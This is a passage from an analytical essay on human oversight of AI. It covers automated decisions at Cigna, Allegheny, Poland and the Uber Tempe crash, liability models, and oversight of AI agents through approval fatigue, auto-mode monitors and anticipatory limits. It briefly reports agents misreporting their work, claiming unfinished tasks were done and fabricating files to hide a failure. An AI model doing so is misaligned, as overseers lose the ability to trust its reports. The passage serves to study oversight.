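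The driver had looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip. The NTSB found that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failing to guard against the complacency that comes with watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from its in-car cameras.

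Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The next year they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and calls the driver a "liability sponge", a term similar to "moral crumple zone".

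The description fits the driver's prosecution better than the crash. She was free to brake at any time, and nobody would have punished her for it. But a person could not do her job well for hours on end, and the NTSB's criticisms of Uber mostly concern that problem. Her phone use made things worse, but Uber should have expected some drivers to use their phones.

### Time, defaults and the price of an override

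| | Evidence apart from the output | Time | Result if nobody disagrees | Obstacles to disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Patient's file, reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average | Denial | Batch signing, speed scorecards |
| Poland | Interview with the person | Too little, according to clerks | The software's category | Fear of supervisors |
| Allegheny | The call and the family's records | Enough to check the records | For mandatory cases, an investigation | Supervisor's approval |
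| Tempe | View of the road | 5.6 seconds from detection, 0.2 from the alarm | The car drives on | None |

Allegheny's workers had to meet a formal requirement before they could decline a mandatory case, yet they still declined about a third of them. Polish clerks could change a category but rarely did. Having independent evidence and time to look at it may therefore matter more than how easily the rules allow an override. The four cases differ in too many ways to establish this, and three of them are well known because something went wrong.

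An employer can also discourage overseers from overriding the AI without forbidding it, for example by requiring a report only when they override. If each report takes 12 minutes and a hospital expects a radiologist to read ten scans an hour, two overrides put the radiologist four scans behind.

Overriding doesn't necessarily have to be effortless. Allegheny's rule makes it harder to leave a child in possible danger than to send an investigator, which is defensible if a missed case of abuse is much worse than a needless visit. Cigna's procedure instead put the effort on the patient, who had to appeal a denial that a doctor could make with a click. A hospital could make approving and overriding take the same effort by asking for written reasons in a random sample of approvals as well as overrides, and by excluding the time spent writing them from its speed targets.

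Fear of reprisal is harder to remove, because either choice can get an overseer into trouble. Htin points out that a social worker gets blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides a risk score before a tragedy, and for enforcing bias if she follows a biased score. Her safer choice is usually the one her colleagues would have made, which tends to be following the score.

EU law only partly protects overseers who disagree with an AI tool. The GDPR forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise their data protection officer for doing the job, but the AI Act has no such rule for overseers. The Act does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a radiologist who overrides a tool 20 times in a week isn't reporting a breach. Her hospital could move her to another post and say the reason was her productivity.

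### A model of contractual penalties

If employers decide how much time and authority overseers have, one way to improve oversight is to make bad oversight expensive for the employer. Bauer models how far contracts could do this. The "penalty" in the model is a payment the firm promises its client if the work goes wrong, not a fine for the overseer.

Suppose a hospital sends its head scans to an outside firm that reads them with AI. The hospital can't tell whether the firm's radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes or merely sign its reports. The firm can make its claim that they can catch mistakes credible by promising a large payment for a wrong report. A firm with capable radiologists can afford this promise because it will seldom have to pay, but a firm without them can't.

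Let *v* be the value of the work and θ the probability that the hospital can prove an error that has occurred. To compensate the hospital on average, the promised payment *L* must be at least v/θ. It also mustn't exceed what the firm can pay, or m·v, where *m* is the multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. If the firm has enough money, the promise therefore works only if

m ≥ 1/θ

For a scan read remotely, Bauer starts from a 78% chance of proving an error. The chance is lower if the person or system checking the report relies on the same AI model that produced it, because both may make the same mistake. If this reduces the chance by 40%, from 78% to about 47% (θ ≈ 0.47), courts would have to enforce payment of at least 2.1 times the loss.

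Since 2015, English courts have enforced payments larger than the loss if they aren't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer assumes that keeping capable people behind the AI could be such an interest, but that a court will recognise it only in cases where these promises can distinguish capable firms from others. Whether they can depends on how much people expect courts to enforce. The expected multiple therefore depends on itself:

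m′ = 1 + λ·F(m)

Here *m* is the multiple that people expect now, and *m′* is the multiple they expect next. F(m) is the share of cases in which *m* is high enough for the promise to work, and λ is the most that courts would add to bare compensation. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, based on a dispute in which the courts accepted a default interest rate of four times the normal rate.

On Bauer's figures, if people expect courts to enforce a payment of twice the loss, the promise works in 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.4, then 3.1, and soon 4. If they start by expecting 1.5 times the loss, the promise works in only about 1% of cases, and the expected multiple falls to 1. Courts then enforce only compensation for the loss, and no firm can use a promise to prove that its overseers are capable. The dividing line between these outcomes is a starting multiple of about 1.77. Two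 countries with the same law could therefore end up with very different contracts because people in each started with different expectations.

Insurance also matters, because a promise is worthless if the firm can't pay. In the model, if insurers withdraw for long enough and firms can cover less than 1.77 times the value of the work, expectations fall to 1. They don't recover when insurers return unless something else, such as a clear ruling from a higher court, shifts them.

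Bauer acknowledges that no court has yet decided whether human capability behind an AI system is a legitimate interest, so the whole argument depends on an untested premise. A computer has checked some of the proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the premises. Firms may also be able to avoid the penalty rule, for no more than the cost of redrafting, by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment.

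The model's biggest gap for this section's question is that it doesn't represent the overseer as an employee with shift lengths, speed targets and supervisors. A firm that faces a large payment for missed bleeds might give its radiologists more time, but it might also tell them to report a bleed whenever they are in doubt, which would raise the false-override rate. The patient also isn't a party to the contract, so the payment goes to the hospital.

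### The argument for negligence liability

Htin would rely on the law of negligence, which lets an injured patient sue without a contract. The argument uses a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P·L

Applying the formula to a whole department can show whether a hospital gives its radiologists too little time. One more minute on each of 1,000 scans takes about 17 hours, which costs about $3,300 at $200 an hour. Suppose the extra time lets the radiologists correct three more of the tool's errors, preventing an average of $2,000 of harm per error, or $6,000 in total. The hospital would then be negligent if it refused them the extra time, unless that time also led to needless overrides that did more than $2,700 of harm.

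Htin argues that courts can't currently apply the formula to AI because nobody knows what a reasonable overseer should have done. If a tool detects patterns that no person can see, the burden of checking it is practically infinite, and a law that requires people to check it ensures that they will fail. Htin would therefore put the main duties on organisations. The deployer would have to design the job around what people can do and train them for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that people can oversee its product. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures to a central database. If a system caused unexplained harm, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

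This puts responsibility on the organisations that set the workload, which the Tempe case supports. Some of the details are less convincing. Htin would make deployers liable if a high-stakes system didn't highlight the data behind its output, but doctors in the chest X-ray study trusted wrong advice more quickly when it pointed to a specific area. Courts could therefore require a feature that makes oversight worse. There is also a defence for developers who follow a standard, but as with any compliance checklist, they could meet it without making oversight effective.

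The Hand formula also gives an awkward result for small claims. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on Cigna's list. Even if half of the denials were wrong, properly reviewing each one could cost more than the harm it prevented. Cigna might have spent less by paying the bills without review, as it had often done before. The judge in the Cigna case didn't need this calculation because he asked whether the company had kept its promise that a medical director would decide.

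A client can claim Bauer's contractual payment without proving that anyone was careless, while negligence law protects people who have no contract. Both require proof that the system or its overseer made an error. EU law will make this somewhat easier to prove. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a log of what the tool reported and when the radiologist signed doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

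### Override rates paired with outcomes

To find out whether overseers have enough time and authority, researchers need to know how often they override the system and how often they are right to do so. Deployers seldom publish either figure. For each case, the record should include:

- the system's original output and the final decision;
- how long the overseer had the case open, and which files she looked at;
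- her workload that day, and any target she had to meet;
- who had to approve an override, and whether they did;
- what later turned out to be true.

The last item is the most expensive, but appeals are a poor substitute for it. If 5% of Cigna's patients appealed, as the company predicted, the results would cover only about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. A random sample would be much more useful. At ten minutes each, independent doctors could review 300 randomly chosen denials in 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent denying all 300,000. If they found 5% of the sampled denials to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

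Comparing quick decisions with slow ones could be misleading, even with good records. Overseers spend longer on difficult cases, so the slow decisions might contain more errors even if the extra time helped. A hospital could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some shifts a lower target and comparing their hit rate and false-override rate with those of other shifts. To look for reprisals, it could check whether staff who override more often later get worse appraisals or less desirable shifts, after allowing for how often they were right.

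A regulator could make matters worse by requiring employers to report override rates but not outcomes. An employer that feared appearing to approve outputs without review could tell its staff to change at least 5% of them, and the easiest way to meet that target would be to change some correct outputs.

Software faults are an easier source of evidence. When a provider corrects a fault, the deployer can rerun old cases, find the outputs that change and check what its overseers did with the faulty ones, without planting an error or putting another patient at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do this in Allegheny because the county disclosed the fault in its tool. They write that such faults are common but that organisations rarely disclose them.

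## Whether one person can oversee AI agents

The hotline workers in Allegheny County judged one report at a time, and no investigator set out until somebody had decided. People who oversee AI agents seldom have that advantage. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers, and any step can change something before a person has checked it.

Suppose the hospital's radiology department has an AI agent handle its bookings. The agent reads referrals, looks up earlier scans, moves appointments and writes to patients, and a booking clerk oversees the agent.

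### What changes when the system acts

The clerk is both the agent's user and its overseer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, she has to pursue her own goal, give permission for actions, check that each step is accurate and safe, and foresee where it will lead. Whenever she stops the agent to check something, she also delays her own work.

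She can't catch up by reading the record afterwards, because it is too long. It contains the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the instructions it passed to them, its changes of plan and its messages to other agents. She may not even be able to find out why the agent moved one patient to Thursday. Agents also sometimes give reasons that don't match what caused their actions, or report a task as finished when it isn't.

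Harm can happen between two checks, since deleting a record or emailing the wrong patient takes only a second. Slower harm can be harder to spot because each action may look reasonable on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns down a disproportionate number of students who want supervision, because their requests come at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal. Similarly, the booking agent could disadvantage patients who don't answer their phones.

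Researchers often report the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against using this figure to infer how long an agent can work alone. The test tasks are comparatively clean, and a hospital couldn't accept a booking system that fails half the time.

### How much one person can review

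If *n* agents each take *a* actions an hour, and the clerk needs *t* seconds to judge one action, the share she can review while doing nothing else is

s = 3,600 / (n·a·t)

Some users run several agents at once. *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an engineer who usually has three or four coding sessions open and checks in when he needs to. If the clerk ran four booking agents that each took 120 actions an hour, judging all 480 actions at 20 seconds each would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes.

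| Time she has per hour | 5 seconds per action | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full hour | All | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 15 minutes | 37.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

If every action has to wait for her approval and she takes 20 seconds over each, the four agents can take only 180 actions an hour, which is what one and a half agents could do at full speed. If actions go ahead unless she objects, the agents keep their speed, but at least 300 actions an hour take effect before she has seen them.

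Choosing which actions to review helps more than finding extra time. Suppose software flags 5% of the actions as risky, these include 80% of the harmful ones, and the clerk stops 70% of the harmful actions she reviews. She would then stop 56% of all harmful actions by spending eight minutes per hour on review. If she spent 15 minutes per hour reviewing randomly selected actions instead, she would stop less than 7%. But the hospital can't know in advance how many harmful actions the software will miss, and the 70% is probably optimistic.

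### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The largest set of figures on it comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take a similar step.

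This figure, like the low override rate in Poland's job centres, means little unless we know how many of the requests were dangerous. Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, in which it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The number of requests may not explain all of that drop, because the testers who got through the most requests may also have been the quickest to click.

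Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, while the testers caught 143. Auto mode had let through only six of those 143, so adding a tester to it would have raised the share of blocked commands to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was making auto mode the default when it published the figures. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in the experiment, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

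At some point, 62% of users had switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may read a plan more carefully because it comes once and covers the whole task, or they may have more opinions about plans than about commands. The clerk might pay more attention if the agent asked her once whether to move Friday's routine scans to Monday, instead of asking about 40 patients separately.

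Human reviewers sometimes stop an agent, as one did in a UK test in July 2026 by refusing an unsanctioned action. But approvals are poor evidence that an action is safe. If each reviewer has a 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, five in a row will all approve it about 48% of the time. Cheng and Cheng suggest that an organisation may be able to automate a decision when people repeatedly approve similar actions. Before the hospital removes a check on those grounds, it should find out what happened after the approved actions, or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

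### When output outgrows review

Software companies offer the best-documented case of what happens to human review as AI produces more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

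Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages refer to the same two periods, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group were therefore doing more substantive review than before but still falling behind.

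The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. This doesn't show that the remaining review was good. Reviewers help decide what gets merged, so if they become more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Reverts are better evidence, but a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. He et al. add that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain, and they treat the rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company could learn more by having independent engineers examine a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed.

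This was one company with an unusually generous AI budget, but similar signs appear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. For "fleet operators", whose work showed much heavier automation, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, and it later fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by people together with AI closed without an explicit review.

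### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, arguing that a person who leaves the work to an agent gets less practice using the vigilance, critical thinking and task knowledge that oversight requires, so she becomes worse at overseeing it.

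Decades of automation research support the claim that oversight requires these abilities. The evidence that people lose them by using AI is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link AI use to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But reduced connectivity during a task may only show that the person is doing less of the work, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether a lasting loss of skill occurs.

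Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are evidence of poor oversight, but they don't show that the developers' oversight had worsened. The drop among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so a night's sleep might have reversed it. Researchers could test for lasting degradation directly by following people who oversee agents over many months and comparing how many errors they catch at the start and at the end. Until somebody does that, lasting degradation is a reasonable inference from related evidence.

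The last step of the argument is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential effect. Developers train AI models partly on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward agents for sounding that way, and later overseers will find it even easier to approve their output without thinking. Parts of this loop have support, since users prefer models that flatter them and researchers have caught agents fabricating files to hide a failure. But this evidence doesn't establish that the whole loop occurs in agents that people use.

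Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect a difficult transition, but people may still learn better habits, such as reviewing plans instead of commands.

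An overseer needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will be enough, and several of their own remedies are tools of this kind, such as asking the overseer which assumption her approval rests on.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the most optimistic view, that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training them on users' ratings brings back the problem of tired raters. Their objections don't rule out the more modest proposal to let software make the routine checks and leave the rest to people. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement, but after Anthropic's experiment, these checks look more like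 the main safeguard against clearly dangerous commands. Those are the easy cases, though, and software that judges actions one at a time could approve every postponed appointment and miss that the same kind of patient keeps having to wait.

### The strain on Article 14

The AI Act predates the widespread use of agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The list is written for an overseer who can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it.

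The booking clerk could press a stop button after the agent had cancelled 40 appointments and rebooked 12. The Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", but 28 patients would then have no appointment, and she couldn't unsend the letters. An automatic kill switch might have acted sooner, but someone would have had to specify its triggers in advance, which is difficult for a system designed to handle new situations. A manual button avoids that difficulty but depends on someone noticing the problem. Zhu and Cai rightly call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

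Gardhouse and colleagues also find the deployer's duties limited, because the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to set up the more complex oversight measures that a provider specifies. If the provider builds the agent on another company's model, that company doesn't have to disclose enough for anyone to explain the agent's behaviour in detail. These rules apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents don't fall into that category.

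### Setting limits before the agent acts

If nobody can review every action, the overseer can still decide beforehand what the agent may do. Baum and colleagues develop this idea, anticipatory oversight, into a full account. The person in charge writes down what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the booking agent, it could include:

- **Purposes:** book every scan within the time the doctor has asked for, and only then try to fill empty slots.
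- **Authorisation boundaries:** never cancel an urgent scan, and never send medical details by email.
- **Considerations:** patients who are hard to reach shouldn't wait longer because of it.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand over to the clerk if a referral is unclear, or if the agent is about to move more than ten appointments in an hour.

The agent then works within these limits, and the person inspects what it did and revises the limits. She might have thought of the point about hard-to-reach patients only after an inspection showed that they were waiting longer. Anticipatory oversight doesn't replace intervention, because the triggers determine when the agent has to call her back.

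Baum and colleagues set three design requirements for the technology and match them to Article 14(4).

| Requirement | What it means | For the booking agent | Matching ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulability | The limits can express reasons and exceptions, not only fixed rules | Urgent scans stay put because delay is dangerous, unless the patient's doctor agrees to a change | Interpret the output correctly |
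| Inspectability | A person can compare many actions with the limits | A weekly summary shows who had to wait longer | Understand the system and monitor it |
| Modifiability | Revisions take effect reliably and in time | A new limit applies the next morning, without retraining | Override the output and stop the system |

The requirements convincingly match the duty to monitor, but they match the duty to override less closely, because improving a rule doesn't restore an appointment the agent has already cancelled. Baum and colleagues fill this gap with tripwires and handovers that bring a person back while the agent is running. They don't match any requirement to the duty about automation bias, although a clerk who skims one reassuring summary after another is surely at risk of it.

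Inspection also takes time. Four agents that each take 120 actions an hour take 3,840 in an eight-hour day. The clerk could judge a random 60 of them in 20 minutes. If a fault affects 5% of actions, that sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example, but the chance is only 45% if the fault affects 1%. Her evidence should come from the booking system's own records, because Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

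They concede that today's agents don't seem to meet the three requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on those requirements. Using it anyway might breach Article 14, depending on the case.

Engineers have always set limits on software before releasing it, so one could object that all this is merely system design. Baum and colleagues answer that oversight takes place while a system is in use, and that using an agent involves a cycle of instruction, action and inspection. The hospital sets the limits for its own patients and changes them in light of what the agent has done. This is a good answer as long as the hospital keeps repeating the cycle. If the head of radiology signs off the limits once and nobody looks at them again for two years, the objection is correct. An inspector could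 ask what the last review found and what changed as a result.

That question also helps answer a second objection, that written limits and regular reports create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that people can follow their method just for show, and claim only that its requirements make this easier to recognise.

### What the shift means for the five accounts

On the harm account, the clerk should stop approving routine actions if she catches as few errors as Anthropic's testers did and software catches most errors. She would do more good reviewing flagged actions and looking for patterns. But the hospital would also need evidence that the new arrangement works. For example, it could plant a forbidden action in a test system to see whether the trigger fires.

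The expert account supports having the limits set by someone who knows which delays are dangerous, probably a radiologist rather than the clerk. One sentence from her could affect thousands of bookings. But she would have to put her tacit knowledge into words, and she would get less practice at the individual decisions she learned it from.

Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which the person who sets the limits owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes it because she had the chance to take precautions. She is not necessarily to blame, since she may be able to show that the limits were sound or that nobody could have foreseen the problem. This seems fair to a head of radiology who can rewrite the limits or withdraw the agent. Demanding the same from a clerk who inherited the limits and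 had no time to inspect anything would put the clerk back in the moral crumple zone.

Anticipatory oversight fits the institutional view well. Baum and colleagues describe it as one layer among several, alongside the provider's duties and the monitoring of systems already on the market. But their account of responsibility covers only a single person in charge. It leaves out cases in which several people share oversight or agents negotiate with one another, including the market panics that worry the Bank of England.

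This shift is hardest to reconcile with the view that the human is there for the people affected. When an agent moves a patient's scan, no human has considered her case. Someone who only set the agent's limits last month is in much the same position as the system's designers, whom the ICO's draft guidance doesn't count as human involvement. Baum and colleagues want affected people to be able to demand an answer, but acknowledge that this takes recognised standing and resources, which no design can supply. For a moved appointment, it may be enough to give the patient the phone number of a clerk who can move it back. If the agent could refuse her the scan, she would have a much stronger claim to have a person consider her case first.
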